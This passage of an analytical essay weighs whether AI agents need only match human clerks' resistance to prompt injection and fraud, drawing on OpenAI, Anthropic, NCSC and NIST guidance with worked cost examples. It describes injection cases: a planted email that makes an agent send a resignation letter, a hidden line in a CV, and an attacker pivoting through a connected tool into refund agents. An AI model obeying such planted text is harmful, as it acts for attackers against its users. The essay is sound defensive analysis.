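OpenAI's public statements come fairly close to this argument. In October 2025 it launched Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. Fortune (2025) quotes a post by Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, saying that people should be able to trust the agent like their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend". This is a human standard, but such a colleague is presumably much harder to fool than the average employee. Stuckey also called this a long-term goal and described prompt injection as an unsolved problem.

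OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) repeats the goal two months later, and adds that nobody is likely ever to fully "solve" prompt injection, any more than scams against people. OpenAI doesn't go on to make the parity argument, even though society already lives with scams against people. It advises users to take precautions that few people would take with their most trustworthy colleague: keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to deal with all their email however it sees fit.

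In its March 2026 article on prompt injection, OpenAI describes a support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. A customer might falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten the worker. The employer expects some of this to work, so software limits how much each customer can get. OpenAI says that a support agent, "human or AI", needs limits like these, and it recommends giving an AI agent the controls that a person in the same position should have. This standard applies to the controls, not to how often attacks succeed. OpenAI also says that better-than-human resistance is "not always feasible or cost-effective", so it seems to accept less resistant models for some jobs.

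Kirk and Daly (2026) similarly argue in *Phishing the agent* that agents need the access policies that companies already apply to people. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for managing such access.

Anthropic also uses employees as a model for conduct, though not for error rates. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should follow an unusual instruction from a business if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, as a new employee would. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it. Claude should also be wary of text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the business or Anthropic, unless it is a request for more caution.

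Several security experts are more sceptical. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) credited OpenAI with taking the problem seriously but remained sceptical of browser agents as a category. Schneier thinks chatbots based on language models aren't trustworthy enough to handle account recovery. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards.

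Neither Schneier nor David C compares the assistant with a clerk. A defender of the parity argument could fairly ask whether the people who ran Clorox's help desk could be trusted with account recovery.

### What companies accept when they hire people

Organisations tolerate their employees' failure rates without approving of them. The tax agency's auditors treated the rate at which its employees complied with social engineering attempts as a defect, and Clorox sued over clerks who allegedly handed out passwords on request. Until recently, employers also had little choice, because they needed people to answer the phone.

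Companies also rarely depend on one clerk's judgement. Suppose fraudsters send an accounts department 100 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, and the clerk believes 20 of them. The company requires a call to the supplier's number on file, which exposes 16 of the 20. A second employee has to approve the payment and stops three of the other four, so one fraudulent payment goes out. The company has accepted a failure rate of 1%, although the clerk alone is fooled 20% of the time.

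Now suppose an AI assistant that also believes 20 of the requests replaces the clerk, and the company drops the phone call to save time. If the second employee still stops three quarters of the fraudulent payments, five go out each year instead of one. The assistant and the clerk would still score the same on a test of gullibility.

One reply is that the company can keep the phone call and put all the same safeguards around the assistant. This is right for limits that software enforces. A payment system that blocks refunds above $50 will block them whether a clerk or an assistant enters the request. Some limits are even easier to apply to an assistant. Kirk and Daly point out that an agent can't leak a secret that nobody gave it. A company could give its assistant access to one customer's record for one conversation and then withdraw it, which would be very awkward to do with a clerk who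 talks to sixty customers a day.

OpenAI has a safeguard, Safe Url, for cases in which an attacker has already convinced the assistant. It is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send an outsider something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information for approval, or blocks the transfer and prompts the assistant to try another way. The nearest human equivalent would be a supervisor who reads all of a clerk's outgoing letters.

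David C describes a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. No employer can suspend a clerk's payroll access while the clerk reads the mail. But the rule greatly limits what an agent can do. Invoices come from outsiders, so an agent that reads one would need somebody else to make the payment.

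Filters are less dependable. Some companies put one between the agent and the outside world to sort malicious messages from ordinary ones. OpenAI says these filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. Filters on employees' email have much the same problem with well-written phishing, so this is no reason to treat the assistant differently. Filtering can still help, as Anthropic's probes did in its coding test.

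Call-backs work with an assistant only if the company doesn't leave them to the assistant's judgement. In tests by He and colleagues, agents checked only about 15% of the claims that needed checking. Clerks also skip checks, and the remedy for both is software that blocks the change until the check is done.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps most when the fraudulent action looks odd. OpenAI describes an attack, found by its automated attacker, in which a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. Almost anyone who saw that letter before it went out would have stopped it. But most people would probably approve a payment to a familiar supplier with two digits of the account number changed. On manipulative websites, people still chose wrongly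 almost half the time when Operator stopped and asked them.

The colleagues an employee can consult are harder to replace. A clerk can ask the person at the next desk whether a caller sounds right. Anthropic says that Claude can't always check claims, take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues, and that it may be the target of deception that is hard to detect from within one conversation. Anthropic gives these as reasons for Claude to be slow to take drastic action when it thinks it has discovered wrongdoing, but they apply equally to a support assistant dealing with an impostor.

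This advantage is easy to overrate. In the tax agency's 2007 audit, few employees reported the call. An assistant can also pass doubtful requests to a person, if the company employs enough people to handle them. Logs can partly replace colleagues' reports. David C recommends recording what the model reads and which tools it uses, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may show up early.

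Anthropic's constitution tells Claude that it doesn't need to act as the last line of defence against misuse, because it can rely on Anthropic and the businesses that use it to have independent safeguards. This is sensible, since a model that treated itself as the only safeguard would refuse far too many requests. But a business might see how careful the assistant is and decide that it needs no other checks. The assistant would then be relying on safeguards the business doesn't have.

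Companies knowingly run the risk that someone will deceive their staff, but they accept only the loss that remains after their safeguards. The parity argument therefore has to compare the clerk and the assistant by that remaining loss.

### Why equal rates can do unequal harm

Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss per success. If an assistant is fooled at the same rate as employees, only the share that succeed is equal. Attackers can make more attempts on an assistant, practise on a private copy, and reuse whatever works on every company with the same model. Buying models from different developers may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

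The average loss can differ as well. A clerk who believes a false story usually does only what the story calls for, whereas prompt injection may let the attacker choose what the agent does next. David C tells developers to judge the possible damage by imagining the attacker has direct access to all the agent's tools. OpenAI says its automated attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

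Speed matters too, because working slowly limits how much a fooled employee can lose. Suppose a clerk can refund up to $50 per chat and handles 60 chats a day. The company can't lose more than $3,000 a day this way, however gullible the clerk is. An assistant with the same $50 limit that handles 6,000 chats a day could lose $300,000. A hundred clerks could in theory lose as much, but only if customers fooled every one of them in every chat. So besides copying the controls that a person should have, as OpenAI recommends, the company needs limits that it never had to write down for people, such as a maximum for all refunds in a day.

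Exceptions made by an assistant are also riskier than those made by a clerk. Anthropic describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it messages, and suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message. It says some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million would use the answer to do harm, while others are fine to answer even if most users mean harm, because the answers would do little damage.

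Anthropic's example is about household chemicals, but the method also works for account recovery. Suppose 1,000 people tell a support assistant that they have lost both their phone and their old email address, and 990 of them are telling the truth. If the assistant makes an exception for everyone, it helps 990 people and gives ten accounts to thieves. That is worthwhile if a stolen account is less than 99 times as bad as a lockout. But once thieves learn that the story works, more of them will use it. With 500 thieves instead of ten, the exception is worthwhile only if a stolen account is less than twice as bad as a lockout. When a clerk makes one exception, thieves have much less reason to expect another.

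Defenders of parity can reply that an assistant's faults are easier to fix than a workforce's. OpenAI uses a language model as an automated attacker, which tests each attack on a simulation of the agent and revises it several times based on the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. After the attacker found a new class of successful attacks in late 2025, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and released the retrained model to all Atlas users. However, OpenAI gives no figures for how much the update helped, and it expects attackers to adapt.

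Repairs of this kind also leave the underlying weakness in place. David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers learned to keep commands separate from data, and the attack is now rare on websites. A language model doesn't separate the two. If a recruiter asks one to score a CV, it receives the request and the CV as a single stream of text, so a candidate can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there may never be a complete fix.

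People can be confused too, and training has not ended fraud, so this doesn't refute the parity argument. But it does mean that a company can't measure its assistant once and rely on the result. Suppose clerks and an assistant both fall for 1% of attempts, until someone finds an attack that works on the assistant 90% of the time and the developer takes five days to fix it. With the same number of attempts every day, those five days more than double the year's successful attacks. If attackers make ten times as many attempts during those days because they have heard about the attack, the year's total is about 13 times as high as it would have been. The clerks' rate varies too, but it is very unlikely to jump from 1% to 90% overnight. Five days may also be optimistic, since Meta took more than six weeks to discover the attack on its support assistant.

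The second premise therefore holds only where something other than the assistant's own judgement limits the total loss, and where somebody keeps measuring.

### Accountability and deterrence

Some people would object to replacing an employee with an AI assistant even if the expected harm were equal. An employer can discipline, dismiss or retrain an employee, and none of these seems to have an equivalent for a program.

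Deterrence adds less than it appears to, because the human rate already includes it. If clerks who could lose their jobs still give in to 5% of impostors, an assistant that gives in to 5% with nothing to fear is no more dangerous. Deterrence also does little for someone who has no idea that anything is wrong. It works better on a clerk who knows the rule and is tempted to skip the check. Employers also need deterrence because a clerk can take a bribe and later claim to have believed the caller. Tests of deception don't measure that risk, and it doesn't apply to an assistant, which has no use for a bribe.

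Retraining mostly favours the assistant, but the company that uses it often can't retrain the model. It can only rewrite the instructions, add a check or wait for a new version, whereas a manager who is unhappy with a clerk can act the same day.

Accountability also means that somebody answers for a loss and, where possible, makes up for it. Individual employees seldom do. Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that employed the clerks, and the jury in the strip-search case made McDonald's, rather than its managers, pay damages. Victims therefore needn't be worse off with an assistant if the company answers for the assistant's mistakes as it would for an employee's. But the company may not do so, because a support assistant may also involve the model's developer and another firm that connected the two, and each can blame the others. Clorox and Cognizant are already blaming each other over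 a few phone calls. A company that defends its assistant by pointing to the human rate should accept the same liability for it as for an employee.

Anthropic says most people would agree that if a user lies to Claude to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to that user. This is as fair for a deceived AI assistant as for a deceived clerk. But shifting responsibility doesn't help the victim much, because the liar has usually disappeared.

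A better reason to hesitate is that two equal test results can deserve different amounts of confidence. Employers have a long record of how clerks behave, including in situations nobody thought to test, but a model released last month has no such record. Anthropic makes a similar point about giving AI systems more autonomy, saying that trust usually depends on insight into someone's intentions and abilities, through direct checks or a track record. This objection weakens with time. A company could try its assistant on a small share of customers and compare the losses with those from clerks after a year, although by then it will probably be using a different model.

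### People who never agreed to the replacement

Customers' lack of consent is, by itself, a weak objection to having an AI assistant guard their accounts. They didn't agree to the clerks' failure rate either, and companies hand their help desks to contractors without asking customers.

The argument is weaker when replacing employees with an AI assistant moves the risk from some people to others. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers and loses ten accounts a year to impostors, whether it uses clerks or an assistant. The clerks' mistakes are equally likely to affect any customer, so each has a 0.1% chance of losing an account that year. The assistant's mistakes all affect the 500 customers who no longer have their old email address. Their chance rises to 2%, twenty times what it was with clerks, even though the company loses the same number of accounts.

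Someone who uses a personal agent is in a better position because they chose it and can keep it logged out or supervise it through OpenAI's Watch Mode. But an agent that reads its user's email also reads other people's information. In OpenAI's example of a malicious email about a company restructuring, the attacker wanted the name and address of an employee who didn't choose the agent and can't restrict it.

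The best reply to all these objections is that refusing an equally good replacement doesn't protect anybody. If clerks lose ten accounts a year and the assistant would lose six, a company that holds out for a perfect assistant loses four extra accounts for each year it waits. Anyone who rejects the assistant because of its failures should say who would do the job instead and how often they fail.

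The argument assumes that the assistant replaces a person, but a browser agent often doesn't. Its user still reads email and visits websites, and can still fall for an ordinary scam. OpenAI says that prompt injection adds a new threat to existing ones, such as user error. If the user and the agent face the same number of attacks and each falls for 2% of them, adding the agent doubles the number of successful attacks.

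The reply also assumes that the company must choose between the clerks and the assistant without improving either. Suppose the assistant saves $500,000 a year in wages and a compulsory call-back would cost $50,000. The company can't justify leaving out the call-back by saying the assistant is no worse than the clerks were.

### Jobs where parity is enough

The parity argument works best for small refunds. The assistant takes over work that clerks used to do, software can limit the size of each refund and the day's total, and the company that chose the assistant bears the loss. If, under those limits, the assistant loses no more money than the clerks did, there is little reason to object. The argument also works for an assistant that sorts customers' emails and drafts replies for a person to send, as long as it can't send anything itself.

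Supplier payments are a harder case, because a single payment can be large and difficult to recover. A human-level rate is enough there only if software enforces the call-back and the payment limit. Then those rules probably protect the company more than the clerk's or the assistant's judgement does.

The argument mostly fails for account recovery. The account owner bears the loss but isn't in the conversation, and a story that fools the assistant once may work for thousands of other accounts. Schneier's verdict seems right for an assistant that decides who owns an account. If separate software makes that decision reliably, it hardly matters how easily the assistant is fooled.

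The argument is weakest for a browser agent logged in to its user's bank and email, because the agent adds to the user's own risk. Willison's scepticism is reasonable in that case, but his objection is much weaker for an agent logged in only to the shop where it is buying something, because an attacker who deceives it gains far less.

In some jobs the human rate was never acceptable. David C asks whether the system can tolerate the risk that remains. That question is useful here because the answer for an AI assistant doesn't depend on how often people fail, and it applies to people as well. A company that can't tolerate one wrong password reset in a thousand shouldn't leave the decision to either an assistant or a clerk.

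## Other standards an AI assistant could be held to

Suppose a shop's refund desk receives 10,000 requests a day, 20 of them fraudulent, and the shop can choose between two AI assistants. The lenient one falls for 10% of the fraudulent requests, or two a day. The strict one falls for 1%, or one every five days, but it also refuses 3% of the honest requests, about 300 a day.

The strict assistant turns away about 166 honest customers for each fraud it prevents. If every refund is $50, the assistant saves the shop $90 a day and withholds about $15,000 a day that the shop owes its customers. Some of them will complain until they get their money, but the loss to customers still far outweighs the savings.

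Under the parity argument, the choice would depend on how often the average employee pays a fraudster. At least four other standards could be used, and they lead to different conclusions about these two assistants.

### Well-trained staff in the same post

An assistant meets this standard if it gives in to attacks no more often than people trained and working in that job, and refuses honest customers no more often than they do. The assistant and the workers must face the same deceptions under fair conditions.

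An AI assistant that replaces a refund clerk is better compared with a refund clerk than with the average employee. Most of the published rates at which people fall for social engineering come from hospital, university or office staff who got a strange email or call in the middle of other work. A refund clerk hears about missing parcels all day and probably knows the usual lies. This standard is also achievable, since some people already meet it, and OpenAI's goal for its browser agent comes close to it.

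Suppose the shop's trained clerks pay 4% of hostile requests and refuse 1% of honest ones. Both assistants then fail, the lenient one because it pays too many fraudsters and the strict one because it refuses too many honest customers. If the standard covered only fraud, the strict one would pass.

The main problem with using trained staff as the standard is that they may not be good enough. Training barely changed click rates in San Diego, and IBM's testers say they have obtained a password reset from every client help desk they tried. Trained staff are also hard to measure. To reliably tell a 4% rate from a 10% rate, the shop would need to send nearly 300 fake requests to its clerks and the same number to the assistant.

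### A procedure followed every time

An AI assistant could be required to complete every step of a sound written procedure before it acts, however convincing the customer is. Skipping a step would count as a failure even if the customer was honest. For help desks, the security firm MDSec recommends calling the employee back on a number that the personnel department has already verified, never on one the caller supplies.

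Companies already hold people to this standard, as Clorox did when it sued over skipped identity checks. Compliance is easy to verify, because the company can search its records for resets without a completed check. Software can also enforce the procedure, so nobody has to spot the lie. In NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for US federal agencies, a login method counts as phishing-resistant only if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in.

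But an assistant can follow a procedure perfectly and still lose money if the procedure checks the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's rule is to confirm the order number and refund only the card used for the purchase. Of the 20 hostile requests, 15 come from impostors seeking someone else's refund, and five come from real customers who falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. An assistant that always follows the rule refuses the impostors but pays all five lying customers. It therefore loses more than the lenient assistant, which pays only two fraudsters a day.

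Calling customers back wouldn't help, because the liars would answer their own phones. Making 10,000 three-minute calls would also take 500 hours a day. The shop could check the carrier's delivery record instead, but it would refuse honest customers whose parcels were stolen from the doorstep.

### A ceiling that tightens with the harm

A ceiling is the maximum success rate for attacks that a company will accept for each kind of action, set in advance and without reference to how people perform. The company could set it by dividing the daily loss it will tolerate by the loss if every hostile request that day succeeded. If the shop tolerates a loss of $100 a day and gets 20 hostile requests a day for $50 refunds, the ceiling is 100 / (20 × 50), or 10%, and the lenient assistant just passes. For $500 refunds the ceiling is 1%, and only the strict assistant passes.

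An AI assistant could be held to fixed limits on its error rates, which wouldn't loosen when people perform badly. NIST already sets such limits for software that checks people's identity. Facial recognition may match an applicant to someone else's photo at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and fail to match the right person at most once in 100. Software that examines identity documents may accept at most 10% of fraudulent ones and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. Because NIST limits both kinds of mistake, a developer can't pass by rejecting everybody. Facial recognition may also perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than it does overall. A similar rule for assistants would identify one whose mistakes all affected a small group of customers.

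A ceiling's main fault is that it means little unless it specifies the attack. For biometric logins, NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 applies to impostors who make no effort to pass as the account's owner. For people who try to fool the sensor, such as with a mask, NIST recommends a limit of 7%, which is 700 times as high. Social engineers always try to deceive, so a ceiling for assistants would have to cover adaptive attacks and specify the number of attempts allowed.

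Attackers also decide how many attempts they make. If the 20 hostile requests become 200, the ceiling for $50 refunds falls from 10% to 1%, and the lenient assistant fails even though its behavior is the same. Low ceilings are also hard to verify, because testers need about 3,000 attacks with no successes to show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below one in 1,000.

### A test of the whole system

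One standard is to test the whole service that customers use, including its payment limits, human reviewers and monitoring. Testers attack the service and count the money or accounts lost, as well as the honest customers who don't get what they are owed. The assistant's own success rate doesn't affect the result.

This standard measures the loss somebody actually bears. OpenAI looks for both a "source", which is a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, because an attack on an agent needs both. A refund desk can't remove the source, because it has to read what customers write, but it can make the sink less dangerous by limiting refunds.

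The lenient assistant can make the better system, although it is ten times as easy to fool. Suppose the shop uses it and limits each customer to one automatic refund every three months. If that limit stops half of the successful frauds, the shop loses $50 a day. With the strict assistant, the shop could have staff review the 300 refusals, but at five minutes each, they would spend 25 hours a day to save less than $100.

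A system test can also find failures that don't involve the assistant's judgement. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, describes a support agent that keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who has taken over a connected scheduling tool uses the agent to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The attacker may not have lied to the support agent at all. The agencies say that analysing such systems component by component is not enough.

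The main fault of a system test is that it covers only one setup at one time. If the shop raises its refund limit before Christmas, the old result no longer applies, and an assistant that looked safe because of the limit may become expensive. The shop therefore still needs to know how easily the assistant is fooled on its own, apart from the rest of the system.

### When the desk resets passwords

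Now suppose the same 10,000 requests, 20 of them hostile, are for password resets, and each stolen account does $5,000 of harm. The lenient assistant causes $10,000 of harm a day and the strict one $1,000, a difference of $9,000, or about $30 for each honest person the strict one turns away. That may well justify making an honest person wait a day, but not locking them out permanently.

If the company still tolerates only $100 of harm a day, the highest acceptable rate of giving in to impostors falls to 0.1%, and both assistants fail. Trained clerks who gave in to 4% of impostors would also fail, because they would cause $4,000 of harm a day. Neither the assistant nor a clerk should decide these cases by judging the caller's story.

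A fixed procedure is the best standard here because the main question is who is asking, and a call-back or a code can usually answer it. NIST's rules for recovering an account that normally requires two proofs of identity give the owner three options:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
- one recovery code plus a login method that still works
- a repeat of the original identity check, if there was one

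The owner also gets a notification every time. NIST bars using security questions to verify identity, which would probably rule out checks like Clorox's fallback of asking for a username and a manager's name.

Some honest owners won't be able to complete the procedure. If 3% can't, that is about 300 a day, as many as the strict assistant turned away. The company can send them to specialists, but the 20 attackers will go there too. Attackers would then make up about one in 16 of the specialists' cases, compared with one in 500 of all requests. At 15 minutes a case, the work would take 80 hours a day, or about ten full-time staff.

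Having specialists review these cases is expensive, but they can examine each one far more carefully than anyone could examine all 10,000. They can still be fooled, and NIST warns that recovery with human help is open to social engineering. A system test of a password desk should therefore concentrate on the specialists. If testers attacked only the assistant, they might report a perfect score while impostors got in through the specialists.

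### What official guidance asks for

The official guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly relies on procedures and safeguards, and doesn't use the rate at which employees are fooled as a standard.

In spring 2025, criminals attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. At Co-op, they got a staff member's password reset before breaking into the network, according to Information Security Buzz. In *Incidents impacting retailers*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Ellison and Whitehouse urged companies to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with high-level access. They didn't suggest an acceptable error rate, but they warned that some attackers will succeed however good the defences are, so companies also need to detect and contain intruders.

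In its July 2025 identity guidelines, NIST tells organisations to choose one of three levels of identity check, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. The middle level should protect against basic social engineering and the highest against advanced social engineering. Organisations must also consider the legitimate users the checks would shut out.

The same guidelines come closest to a standard for human performance. Staff who compare faces with photos or inspect documents must have training and a yearly assessment, but NIST sets no pass mark, whereas software that does the same work has to meet numerical limits. This apparent double standard is partly practical, because testers can run software on many thousands of cases and one faulty program can affect everyone who applies.

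The joint guidance of May 2026 on AI agents is stricter about which tasks they do than about how often they make mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also say that a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A $50 refund probably counts as low-risk, but resetting an account password probably doesn't, so using an assistant like Meta's for that would go against the advice.

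The agencies set no numerical limit and don't compare agents' mistakes with employees'. They warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's advice to copy the controls a human agent should have. But they rely on human approval, which assumes that the approver will catch what the agent missed, and they give no figures for how often that happens.

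DIGIT reports that the NCSC also considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. In August 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

Numerical limits for agents may come later. In January 2026, NIST (2026) was still asking the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. In February it launched a standards programme for agents, which the law firm Pillsbury says covers testing and may lead to further guidance.

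### What developers would have to publish

| Standard | What to measure | What to publish with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Successful attacks and false refusals, for staff and assistant | The staff's job and training, and the number of tests |
| Fixed procedure | Actions taken without every required check | The steps, and the share of honest customers who can't complete them |
| Ceiling | Successful attacks for each kind of action, and false refusals | The ceiling, how the harm determines it, and the attempts allowed |
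| Whole system | Losses after all safeguards, and honest customers left unserved | The setup, the date, and results with each safeguard switched off |

A developer that sells a model to other companies can test it against a maximum attack success rate before release. It usually can't test the whole system, because each buyer chooses its own limits and reviewers. A company that uses the model to run a refund desk, for example, has to test that system itself, and its customers can judge the risk only if it publishes the results. Both the developer and the company can publish success rates without releasing the attacks that worked.

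There is also a precedent for publishing results. NIST requires identity services to publish the test results for their facial recognition and document-checking software. Its slides on the guidelines also list figures to track once a service is running, including pass and failure rates, suspected and confirmed fraud, and how long complaints take to resolve. The slide doesn't give target values for these figures.

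Counting confirmed frauds is a poor way to test an assistant, because a successful liar looks just like a customer whose parcel really went missing. If the shop discovers only a quarter of its frauds, it will count one every two days when the lenient assistant is allowing two a day. The shop can correct for this by planting fraudulent requests among the 10,000, since it knows the assistant should refuse them. It should also plant requests that imitate unusual but honest ones, or it won't notice the 300 customers a day whom a stricter assistant turns away.
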